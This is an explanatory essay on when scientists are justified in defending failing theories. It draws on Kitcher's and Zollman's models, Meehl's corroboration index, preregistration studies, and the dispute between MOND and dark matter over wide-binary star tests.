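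After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and within a few years they had made up for the lost papers. Most of these scientists came from outside the field and had not been the star's rivals within it. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

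Few of the star scientists controlled grants or journals when they died, so they had seldom kept others out that way. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. They were also slower to enter the field after a star's death if the star's collaborators formed a close group or held influential posts.

The study supports only part of Planck's claim. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and citations. They did not examine whether the dead scientists had been defending failed theories, whether the newcomers' ideas were closer to the truth, or what anyone believed. A field can change direction after a star scientist dies even if every surviving colleague still thinks the star was right.

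## Can stubborn researchers help a field find the truth?

A scientist who defends a failing theory may be wrong to trust it but still help other scientists by testing whether it can recover. If everyone dropped a theory at its first serious failure, a field could permanently lose good theories. Philosophers have debated this since the 1960s, and some have built mathematical models to work out when stubbornness helps a field.

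### Kuhn and Popper on dogma

In 1961 Thomas Kuhn gave a talk in Oxford on the function of dogma in science. He thought that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they take the ruling theory for granted and use it to solve detailed puzzles. When a scientist can't solve a puzzle, colleagues normally blame the scientist, not the theory. Kuhn defended this habit because every theory has weak points, and a scientist who stopped to examine each one would get little else done. Patient work within the theory eventually reveals which problems are severe, so scientists know where to direct their criticism.

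Popper replied in the volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave that Kuhn's normal scientist had been badly taught and was "a victim of indoctrination". But in the same essay he wrote that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play", because people who give in to criticism too easily never discover how powerful their theories are. He had made a similar remark in a footnote to an essay in his 1963 book. Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, points out that the footnote was not in the essay when it was first published in 1940.

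Rowbottom thinks both men went wrong by working out how one scientist should behave and then recommending that to every scientist. Some could develop a theory while others attack it, which leaves the question of how many should do each. He also doubts that either job requires dogma. A scientist can suspect an auxiliary assumption without being committed to the theory's core, and can work out a theory's consequences without believing it.

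### Believing a theory and working on it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory (treating it as true or as the best available) and pursuing it (working on it). He thought a scientist could reasonably accept the theory that had solved the most problems while pursuing a newer one that was making faster progress.

This seems to remove the conflict between what is reasonable for one person and what helps the field, since everyone can believe the best-supported theory while some people work on another. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, objects that someone who cares only about reaching the truth herself has little reason to work on a theory she thinks is probably false, because what she builds on it will probably be false too. Her choice makes sense only if other people are working on the rival theory and she cares whether the whole group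 succeeds.

Kitcher illustrates the problem with eighteenth-century chemistry. Most chemists believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry replaced the theory. Kitcher imagines that one experiment in 1787 moved the support for phlogiston from 51% to 49%. If every chemist had worked on the theory with the most support, all of them would have switched as soon as the news spread, though the evidence was almost evenly balanced.

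He is therefore grateful for scientists like Joseph Priestley and Alexander du Toit. Priestley defended the mistaken theory of phlogiston long after nearly everyone else had given it up. In the 1920s and 1930s, du Toit kept working on Alfred Wegener's correct theory that the continents move, although geophysicists had apparently shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large. It is hard to tell how much du Toit's persistence mattered, because the evidence that convinced most geologists in the 1960s came largely from new studies of magnetism in rocks and on the sea floor.

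### Dividing researchers between two methods

Kitcher's model shows why a group can do better by putting some people on the less promising option. Suppose that 20 chemists want to discover the structure of a molecule. X-ray photographs would succeed with a probability of 0.6 if unlimited numbers of people worked on them, and building models by guesswork would succeed with a probability of 0.3. With *n* people, a method's chance of success is

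*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is its chance with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. If *k* is 0.2, each new person closes about 18% of the gap that remains, so the early recruits add much more than the later ones. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work, so the two chances add up.

| People using X-rays | People building models | Chance that X-rays work | Chance that models work | Total |
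|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The twentieth person on X-rays adds only about 0.002 to the group's chance of success, but would add 0.05 as the first person to build models. Writing *N* for the number of chemists, the best number to put on X-rays is

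(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k* = (4 + 0.69) / 0.4 = 11.7,

so 12 should use X-rays and 8 should build models. If there were only three chemists, they should all use X-rays, because the formula gives a number larger than three.

Chemists can divide themselves between two methods without any of them being stubborn. Suppose that each wants to win a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a chance of about 0.03, and one who switched to building models would have a chance of 0.05. People keep switching until 15 are using X-rays and 5 are building models, and the group's chance of success is then 0.76. Kitcher suggests that perseverance and personal investment might help to divide a field in the same way, but his model gives no reason to prefer them to ambition, or to a funding body that pays for both methods.

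Self-interest can also fail to spread researchers across methods. If a method needs several people before it makes progress, nobody gains by being the first to try it, so everyone may stay with the other one. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once.

### How a group can settle too early

Kitcher's chemists know each method's chances, but real researchers usually have to learn them by trying the methods. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in 2007 with a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had introduced. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors choosing between two drugs. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. The simulation then runs as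 follows:

1. Each doctor starts with a random probability that the new drug is better.
2. Each doctor gives a batch of patients, say 1,000, whichever drug that doctor thinks is better.
3. Doctors see their own results and those of the doctors they are linked to.
4. They all revise their probabilities by Bayes's theorem and choose again.

If every doctor goes back to the old drug, their patients provide no more evidence about the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent.

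Suppose only three of ten doctors favour the new drug, and they put the probability that it is better at 0.52, 0.55 and 0.57. The least confident of the three has an unlucky batch with only 460 cures, which happens about once in 200 batches. The other two get exactly 500, which is no evidence either way. The unlucky batch multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by 0.73. If all ten doctors see every result, the three probabilities fall to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.49, and everyone uses the old drug from then on.

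Suppose instead that the ten doctors are linked in a ring, where each sees the results of only two neighbours, and that the three sit side by side in order of confidence. The unlucky doctor and the middle one give up, but the third never hears about the bad batch and keeps testing the new drug, with a probability of 0.57. If the third doctor's next batch has 520 cures, the middle doctor's probability rises from 0.47 to 0.51, and two doctors are testing the new drug again.

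Zollman compared different networks with three to ten members, and every possible network of six. Networks with more links agreed sooner but were more often wrong. In a 2010 paper he argued that a temporary variety of opinion helps, and that strong initial beliefs can preserve it just as missing links can. In that paper's model, a doctor's initial belief works like a memory of earlier patients. A doctor who remembers curing 3 patients out of 4 expects a success rate of 75%, which falls to 48% after a batch with 480 cures in 1,000. A doctor who remembers 1,500 cures in 2,900 patients expects 52%, which falls only to 51% after the same batch, so this doctor keeps using the drug.

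When all the doctors started with strong beliefs, the fully linked groups did best, because the doctors needed plenty of evidence to change their minds. Groups with both strong beliefs and few links did badly, and many had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

### Confirmation bias in a group

Zollman's stubborn doctors still take account of every result they see. Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, instead simulated people who ignore some of the evidence that doesn't fit their beliefs. Everyone shares results with everyone else, and the two options succeed 50% and 49.9% of the time. Before using a colleague's batch of 1,000 trials, a person works out how probable that result would be if their current beliefs were right. They then accept it with a probability of

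λ^*t*,

where λ is the probability of the result and *t* is the strength of the bias. If λ is 0.1, an unbiased person (*t* = 0) always accepts the result, a person with *t* = 0.25 accepts it 56% of the time, and a person with *t* = 0.5 accepts it 32% of the time. People always accept their own results.

Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulated groups for each setting, up to *t* = 0.75. The stronger the bias, the more often groups agreed on the better option. People who favoured it were slower to abandon it after unlucky results, so the group went on testing both. But biased groups also took longer to agree. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased still hadn't after 30,000. A group that has to act soon might do better with less bias.

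The benefit disappears if the bias is absolute. When people always rejected results that seemed too improbable, some who favoured the worse option never accepted the evidence against it, and the group split permanently into two camps.

Part of the benefit may come simply from people taking in less evidence. Even the most likely number of successes in 1,000 trials has a probability of only about 0.025. With *t* = 0.25, people would ignore that result about 60% of the time, although it is exactly what they expected. Their groups therefore resemble Zollman's groups with few links, as well as groups of people defending their opinions.

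The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggest that confirmation bias also helps by leading people who disagree to find the best arguments for each side, which the group can then compare. This fits the finding that people with higher IQs think of more arguments for their own side. The group benefits only if it judges the arguments fairly. The philosopher Uwe Peters similarly argues that researchers' desire for a particular conclusion can make science more reliable even when it distorts their own thinking.

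### How far to trust the models

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated Zollman's simulations with groups of 4 to 100 people, batches of up to 6,000 trials and larger differences between the options. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination. Groups with few links between researchers did better only when the group and batches were small and the options differed very little. Otherwise, fewer links only slowed everyone down. If the new drug worked 60% of the time, for example, a batch of 1,000 patients would almost never make it look worse than the old one.

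Gabriel and O'Connor defend the tiny difference as a way to represent problems that people find hard. That is reasonable for a model, but a doctor might not care much about one extra cure in every thousand patients. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed Zollman's assumptions about how theories succeed, how scientists interact and how they decide what to work on. They found that the effect of links between scientists depends heavily on the circumstances. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* concludes that researchers should not draw lessons about real science from such simulations without more thorough checks.

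Zollman's main historical example has also turned out to be doubtful. Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, but for decades doctors blamed acid. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, because he had used an unsuitable stain. According to the usual account, his study persuaded everyone else to abandon the bacterial theory, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

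Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language medical papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found hardly anyone still working on the bacterial theory, so Palmer could not have persuaded many people to drop it. One search for papers on ulcers and bacteria produced only ten, and most of those were about something else. Radomski and colleagues add that publicising a mistaken study also makes it more likely that someone will notice the mistake, an effect the models leave out. Two researchers had drawn attention to the staining problem in 1940, and Palmer cited them.

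Stubborn researchers might still have helped in the ulcer case, since a few people who kept looking for bacteria in the 1940s could have found them sooner. If so, the problem was that too few people pursued the theory, as in Kitcher's model, rather than that news of one bad result spread too fast.

### Stubbornness that hides failures

In all these models, stubborn people may ignore a colleague's data, but they report their own results fully and accurately, so the group eventually receives the evidence that corrects them. But in real life, people who rescue a theory often do so by reinterpreting their own failures.

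Even slight dishonesty, or sincere excuse-making, can reverse the result. Suppose a researcher in Gabriel and O'Connor's model favours the worse option and gets a typical batch, with 499 successes and 501 failures. The researcher decides that 5 of the failures were badly run trials and leaves them out. The reported success rate is then 499/995, or 50.2%, which is higher than the true rate of the better option. A larger batch doesn't help, because the researcher will leave out the same share of the failures. The group now agrees on the wrong option because it shares information, and a person who ignored this researcher's reports would be better off.

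The options in the models differ so little that a small distortion is enough to change the result, but real distortions can be large. Many disappointing tests of ego depletion probably went unpublished, so other psychologists kept working on the theory without knowing its full record.

Kitcher's account of rival theories depends on a similar assumption, that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true. He admits in a footnote that a realistic model would have to allow for ingenious people who make a false theory look plausible. The group learns less from giving a theory's defenders time when they are more skilled at explaining away failures. Feyerabend objected that nobody can say how long to wait, and this objection is also harder to answer when defenders control what the others see.

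Zollman has since simulated communities of biased scientists. These can do better than unbiased communities, but small changes in who is linked to whom can turn an excellent biased community into a terrible one. In real fields the links are also unequal, and outsiders may avoid a leading scientist's subject until that scientist dies.

*Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements* argues that the models at best justify persisting with a line of research, not with a belief. A scientist who gives a theory a probability of 0.1 can keep testing it and tell colleagues both the probability and the results. The group still gets the variety of research it needs, and she has no reason to hide anything.

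Le Verrier kept Newton's law but published the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so others could look for a different explanation. Einstein kept quiet about his draft theory's failure to explain the whole anomaly, so his colleagues could not take that failure into account. Vohs published a test whose result went against her defence of ego depletion, and other psychologists could use the result whether or not they accepted her reasons for running it.

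## How can one tell when a theory is still worth defending?

Lakatos asked whether changes to a theory predict new facts, but he gave no way to weigh a few successes against a few failures. The psychologist Paul Meehl tried to supply one. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he argues that a theory is worth rescuing only if it has already made predictions that would probably have failed if the theory were false.

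### The chain from theory to observation

Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, imagines a psychologist who thinks that introverts and extraverts differ in how much they want company under stress. To cause stress, she tells some students that they got an F in an exam. Then she has them make up stories about pictures, and scores the stories for signs of wanting company. Her prediction depends on five things:

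- The theory itself, which Meehl writes as *T*.
- Other theories about the mind (*A*ₜ), such as that news of an F makes students anxious.
- Assumptions about instruments (*A*ᵢ), such as that the stories reveal a wish for company.
- The assumption that other things are equal (*C*ₚ), so that nothing else pushes the result the opposite way. A good student who is told that he failed may be angry, because he knows that somebody made a mistake.
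- The conditions of the experiment (*C*ₙ), for example that the assistant did not cut some stories short.

Meehl writes the whole chain as

(*T* · *A*ₜ · *A*ᵢ · *C*ₚ · *C*ₙ) → (*O*₁ ⊃ *O*₂),

which means that if all five hold, anyone who observes *O*₁ (say, introverts who have just heard that they failed) will also observe *O*₂ (a certain pattern in their stories). A failure doesn't show which of the five is to blame. If each of the four besides the theory has a 0.8 chance of holding, all four hold only 41% of the time. By Strevens's formula, a failure then lowers a confidence of 0.50 in the theory only to 0.37.

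### Money in the bank

Meehl accepts a change made after a failure if it leaves the theory's core alone, meets Lakatos's two conditions by making new predictions, some of which come true, and draws on ideas the theory already contains. Following Lakatos, he recognises three kinds of ad hoc change, one for each of the last three requirements. Suppose the introvert experiment fails. The psychologist could say that the students were in an odd mood that day, which predicts nothing new. She could say that anger hid the effect among the good students, which predicts that it will appear among the average students, and then not find it there. Or she could say that the effect appears only in winter, which might turn out to be true but has nothing to do with her theory.

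This is a wider use of "ad hoc" than the usual one. Vulcan would count, for example.

Even an acceptable change may not be worth making. Under what Meehl calls the Lakatos principle, scientists should defend a theory this way only if it has "money in the bank", meaning a good record of predictions. It made sense to look for Vulcan in 1859 because Newton's theory had such a record, which a new theory lacks if its first prediction fails.

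Under the Salmon principle, named after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a theory must predict something that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false in order to earn credit. A weather theory that predicts rain some time next April will impress nobody. If it correctly names the five days on which rain will fall, people will take notice, because there are 142,506 ways to pick five days out of 30. They will take it very seriously if it also gives the correct number of millimetres for each day.

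Many psychological theories predict only that one group will score higher than another. Meehl thought that success with such predictions gave a theory almost no support, because nearly everything about people is related to nearly everything else, which he called the crud factor. When he and David Lykken compared every pair of variables in a large set of data, 92% of the pairs had a statistically significant relationship, including the Lutheran church body that boys belonged to and the practical courses they liked at school. In a large enough study, a worthless theory that predicts the direction of a difference will be right about half the time. Meehl considered a record of seven successes and three failures on such predictions close to worthless as evidence.

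### Scoring a prediction

Meehl turned the Salmon principle into a number. In Meehl's *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), the score for one test is

*C* = (1 − *I*/*S*)(1 − *D*/*S*).

*S* is the range of results that seemed possible beforehand, which he called the *Spielraum* (German for "room to move"). *I* is the width of the range the theory allows, and *D* is how far the result falls outside that range. The first bracket measures how much the theory rules out (its intolerance), and the second measures how close its prediction came to the result. The theory's overall score is the average of its scores on all its tests.

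Suppose a result can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so *S* is 2. One theory predicts a value between 0.1 and 0.3, and another predicts only a value above 0.

| Prediction | Result | Intolerance | Closeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.675 |

The narrow prediction scores much higher than the vague one, even though it missed and the vague one succeeded. Meehl intended this, because a theory that makes a precise prediction and comes close probably has something right.

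The last row shows a weakness in the score, because the narrow prediction gets even the direction wrong and still outscores a vague prediction that came true. This happens because the range of results treated as possible is generous. If results outside −0.5 to 0.5 had never been likely, *S* would be 1 and the narrow prediction would score 0.40, below the vague prediction's 0.50. A score therefore depends on what people agree was possible. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, explains that this range can come from a scale's limits, physical facts or background knowledge. For IQ, Meehl suggested 55 to 145.

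Meehl called the index crude and hoped researchers would improve it by checking it against a large sample of theories from the history of science. He also left aside whether a theory's prediction came before or after the result. This matters when someone tries to rescue a theory, because anyone who picks an auxiliary assumption to fit a known result can get a perfect score.

### Should anyone be trying to refute models?

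Meehl (1967) pointed out that more precise measurements make it harder for a theory to pass a test in physics but easier in psychology. A theory in physics usually predicts a number, while a theory in psychology usually predicts only that there is some difference, which is easier to find with more precise measurements.

The statistician Andrew Gelman returned to this paper in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and…* (2026). He accepts the diagnosis, but doesn't think psychologists should respond by building strong theories like those of physics and trying to refute them, because models of human behaviour, such as prospect theory, are gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit exactly. He would rather build the best model he can, collect data until its faults show, and then improve it, with "small falsifications every step of the way". He compares a model to a car that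 its owner keeps repairing until repairs cost more than a new one.

The two are closer than this suggests. Meehl also thought nearly all theories are false in some detail, and he cared how near they come to the truth. A theory of the Sun as a ball of hot gas, mostly hydrogen, surely has some numbers wrong, but it is much better than the ancient idea that the Sun is a glowing lump of iron. He also didn't demand exact numbers from psychologists. He thought they could predict a range, the shape of a curve, or a match between the values given by two different methods.

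Gelman's approach also needs a way to tell when a model is no longer worth repairing. A model with an added parameter always fits the old data at least as well as before, which is why Akaike's criterion penalizes each parameter. Someone who only expands a model and never checks it on new data could go on adding parameters indefinitely.

Rubin (2025) suggests that psychologists' sense of crisis after so many failed replications may come partly from following Popper. On Lakatos's view, a failed replication does not logically refute a theory about causes, so it need not be a crisis. But a Lakatosian still has to look at how the theory's defenders responded.

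### Questions to ask about a rescue

Five questions pick out most of what has separated good rescues from bad ones:

- Could somebody test the new assumption separately, and has anybody done it? Chadwick tested whether Pettersson's assistants could count flashes, and settled the matter.
- Does the rescue forbid anything that the theory used to allow? "All bread is nourishing, except in that region" forbids less than before. Le Verrier's proposal forbade an empty patch of sky where he said Neptune would be.
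- Did the defenders say beforehand which result would count as a failure? If not, they can decide afterwards that the test was never a fair one.
- How many rescues have there been, and has each one lowered the defenders' confidence? Four sensible rescues in a row can take a theory from 0.90 to 0.19.
- Would the defenders accept the same excuse from a rival? Tetlock's experts excused their own failures as near misses but almost never excused anyone else's.

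It can be fair to count a theory's successes in its favour without counting its failures against it. Meehl complained in 1978 that researchers who do this are playing "heads I win, tails you lose". A post on Error Statistics replies that a small study may have had little chance of detecting a real effect, so its failure need not be evidence against the effect, even though its success can be good evidence for it.

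The reply is right about successes but goes a little too far about failures. Suppose a study has a 0.3 chance of detecting a real effect and a 0.05 chance of a false alarm. A success multiplies the odds on the effect by 6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.7/0.95, or 0.74. One failure means little, but ten in a row would lower confidence in the effect from 0.90 to 0.30. With a 0.9 chance of detection, which Meehl recommended as a minimum, a single failure multiplies the odds by 0.11. A researcher who dismisses failures because the studies were too small should therefore run a bigger one.

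### Do the recommended remedies work?

Some scientific practices force people to answer these questions before they know the result. In advance registration, researchers publish their plan before collecting data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a clear benefit. After that date, researchers had to declare in advance which outcome they would judge by, and only 2 of the 25 later trials reported one. In psychology, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the 152 ordinary papers and 44% of the 71 registered reports.

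Neither comparison was an experiment. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved by 2000, so new drugs had to do more to show a benefit, and psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt. But gaps this large are hard to explain unless many failures used to go unreported. Registration has less effect on what people conclude. Baumeister went along with the plan for the 2016 replication of ego depletion but rejected the test afterwards.

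An adversarial collaboration goes further, because supporters of rival theories design the test together and agree on what each theory predicts. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published the results of one that tested two theories of consciousness, integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory. Brain recordings from 256 people conflicted with important predictions of both. Supporters of each theory still defend it, but the collaboration made it clearer to everyone else which predictions had failed. Stagnaro and colleagues had earlier done something similar on a smaller scale, agreeing on their panel of participants with a member of Kahan's team.

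A person can also consider how he would judge the evidence if it pointed the other way. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with new instructions. They told some students to be as fair and unbiased as a judge, and others to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the reverse. Telling students to be fair made little difference, but having them ask the question largely removed the bias. The question is almost the same as asking whether one would accept an excuse from a rival. The students used it on one occasion, to judge studies that other people had supposedly done, so the experiment doesn't show that it would help someone judge his own theory over many years.

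### Dark matter or a new law of gravity?

Astronomers now face a choice like Le Verrier's. Gas and stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the visible matter's gravity can explain, if Newton's law holds there. Most astronomers infer that galaxies contain dark matter, an unseen substance that acts mainly through gravity. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead, an idea now known as modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. *A Mini Review of some Dark Matter/BSM Physics and a Bit More* (2025) notes that each approach has succeeded once before, with the discovery of Neptune as unseen matter and with a new theory of gravity that explained Mercury's orbit.

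MOND departs from Newton's law when the acceleration falls below a constant, *a*₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. That is some 80 billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface. Far below *a*₀, the acceleration is √(*a*₀*g*), where *g* is what Newton's law would give. For an object moving at speed *v* in a circle of radius *r* around a mass *M*, this means

*v*²/*r* = √(*a*₀*GM*/*r*²), so *v*⁴ = *a*₀*GM*,

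where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant. The radius has dropped out, so the speed should be the same at every distance from the centre. A galaxy with 16 times the ordinary matter should also rotate exactly twice as fast.

These predictions are narrow. *Comparison of MOND and Verlinde's emergent gravity in dwarf spheroidals* (2026) reports that observers later confirmed the relation between mass and speed, and Milgrom's predictions for faint, spread-out galaxies. *Merging Galaxy Clusters and the Search for New Physics of Dark Matter* (2026), a review that favours dark matter on larger scales, calls MOND compelling for single galaxies and notes that real galaxies scatter little around its predictions. By Meehl's standard, MOND's successful predictions justify some defence of it.

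Each side nevertheless accuses the other of making excuses. Dark-matter researchers expect that better simulations of feedback, the effect of exploding stars and black holes on a galaxy's gas, will eventually reproduce the pattern that MOND predicted. The astronomer Stacy McGaugh calls this hope "an unobtainable chimera" in *Why the search for particle dark matter is really hopeless, part 2* (2026), a post on his blog, Triton Station. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) says that the standard cosmological model, which includes dark matter, can account for the pattern, and that MOND's supporters have no theory that matches the model's successes beyond galaxies and no new prediction that could decisively test MOND. Antoniou (2025), in *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?*, reports that the philosophers Patrick Duerr and William Wolf judged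 MOND severely ad hoc.

Separate tests reveal problems for both. Experiments have found no dark-matter particles and have excluded many candidates. Suppose an astronomer began 95% sure that dark matter exists, and experiments have since ruled out 80% of the kinds she thought likely. Her confidence should fall to about 79%, which still leaves dark matter well ahead. She can only calculate this if she wrote down the likely kinds beforehand. Someone who adds a new kind of particle after each failure will never have to lower their confidence.

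MOND has trouble explaining clusters of galaxies. Combes (2026), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters*, studied 106 of them and found that MOND needs 4 to 10 times less mass than Newton's law does, but still more than astronomers can see. She considers whether the rest could be ordinary matter that gives off no light, such as burnt-out stars or dense clouds of cold gas. *Is MOND an Emergent Effective Law of a Complex Dark Matter Sector?* (2026) argues that any need for unseen matter undermines MOND's core idea. That seems too strong, because MOND's core is a law about weak accelerations, which doesn't require astronomers to have already found all the ordinary matter. But Combes's proposal is a rescue, and it will count in MOND's favor only if somebody finds the clouds or the dead stars.

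Both sides of the debate over MOND judge their rival's excuses more harshly than their own. MOND's supporters object to unseen matter in galaxies but rely on some in galaxy clusters. Their opponents trust future simulations to explain galaxies but give MOND less credit for promises about the universe as a whole. The criticism that MOND offers only promises at that scale is partly out of date. An early attempt to fit MOND into a relativistic theory failed, but *How does a MOND cosmology fare on Gpc scales?* (2026) cites newer versions that can explain the pattern in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Astronomers had measured that pattern before anyone devised these versions, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

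These questions don't settle how to weigh MOND's precise success in galaxies against dark matter's wider success elsewhere. Meehl wanted a separate score for the variety of situations in which a theory makes predictions, but he never worked one out. Dark matter does better on variety because it helps explain galaxy clusters, the microwave background and galaxy formation, as well as the rotation of single galaxies. This gives most astronomers a good reason to prefer it, but they still need to explain Milgrom's relation in terms of dark matter if MOND is false.

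### A test with pairs of stars

MOND makes the sort of decisive prediction that its critics say it lacks about pairs of stars that orbit each other at thousands of times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Their pull on each other is weak enough for MOND to apply, and there is too little dark matter nearby to affect them. MOND predicts that this pull is about 1.44 times as strong as it would be under Newton's law, so the stars should move about 20% faster.

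In 2023 the astronomer Kyu-Hyun Chae used measurements from the European satellite Gaia to report a gravitational pull 1.43 times as strong as Newton's law predicts, give or take 0.06. Researchers using Gaia data have disagreed about the extra pull ever since, and four papers from the first seven months of 2026 split evenly. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (2026) found it in 36 pairs of stars with accurately measured motions. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) applied strict rules for excluding bad data and found no extra pull. In its cleanest sample, Newton's law was up to 1,500 times likelier than MOND. *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) also agreed with Newton. *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) then reworked the critics'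 methods and still reported the extra pull.

The dispute is about auxiliary assumptions. Some pairs of stars have an unnoticed third star, whose gravity makes the other two seem to move too fast. Researchers have to estimate how many pairs do and decide which measurements are good enough to keep. These choices can change the answer, and everyone has been making them on data that others had already analysed.

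The two camps now have a chance to do otherwise. Gaia's fourth data release went public in December 2026 (Max Planck Institute for Astronomy, *A Bonanza for Astronomy*, 2026). It covers almost twice as long a period as the previous release, which should make hidden third stars easier to find. The camps could agree on the rules for excluding pairs before either analyses the new data, and test each other's methods on simulated pairs where the right answer is known.

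MOND's supporters would also have to say what they would accept as a failure. The predicted speeds depend on how gravity changes over from Newton's law to MOND's around *a*₀, and supporters who could choose that changeover afterwards might explain away a disappointing result. *The deep-MOND limit* (Milgrom, 2025) partly addresses this by separating predictions that every version of MOND shares from those that only some versions make. If a shared prediction fails, changing to another version won't help. Supporters of dark matter can't blame unseen matter for an extra pull between two stars, so if both camps' methods found one, they would also have to admit that Newton's law fails at weak accelerations, whether or not dark matter exists.
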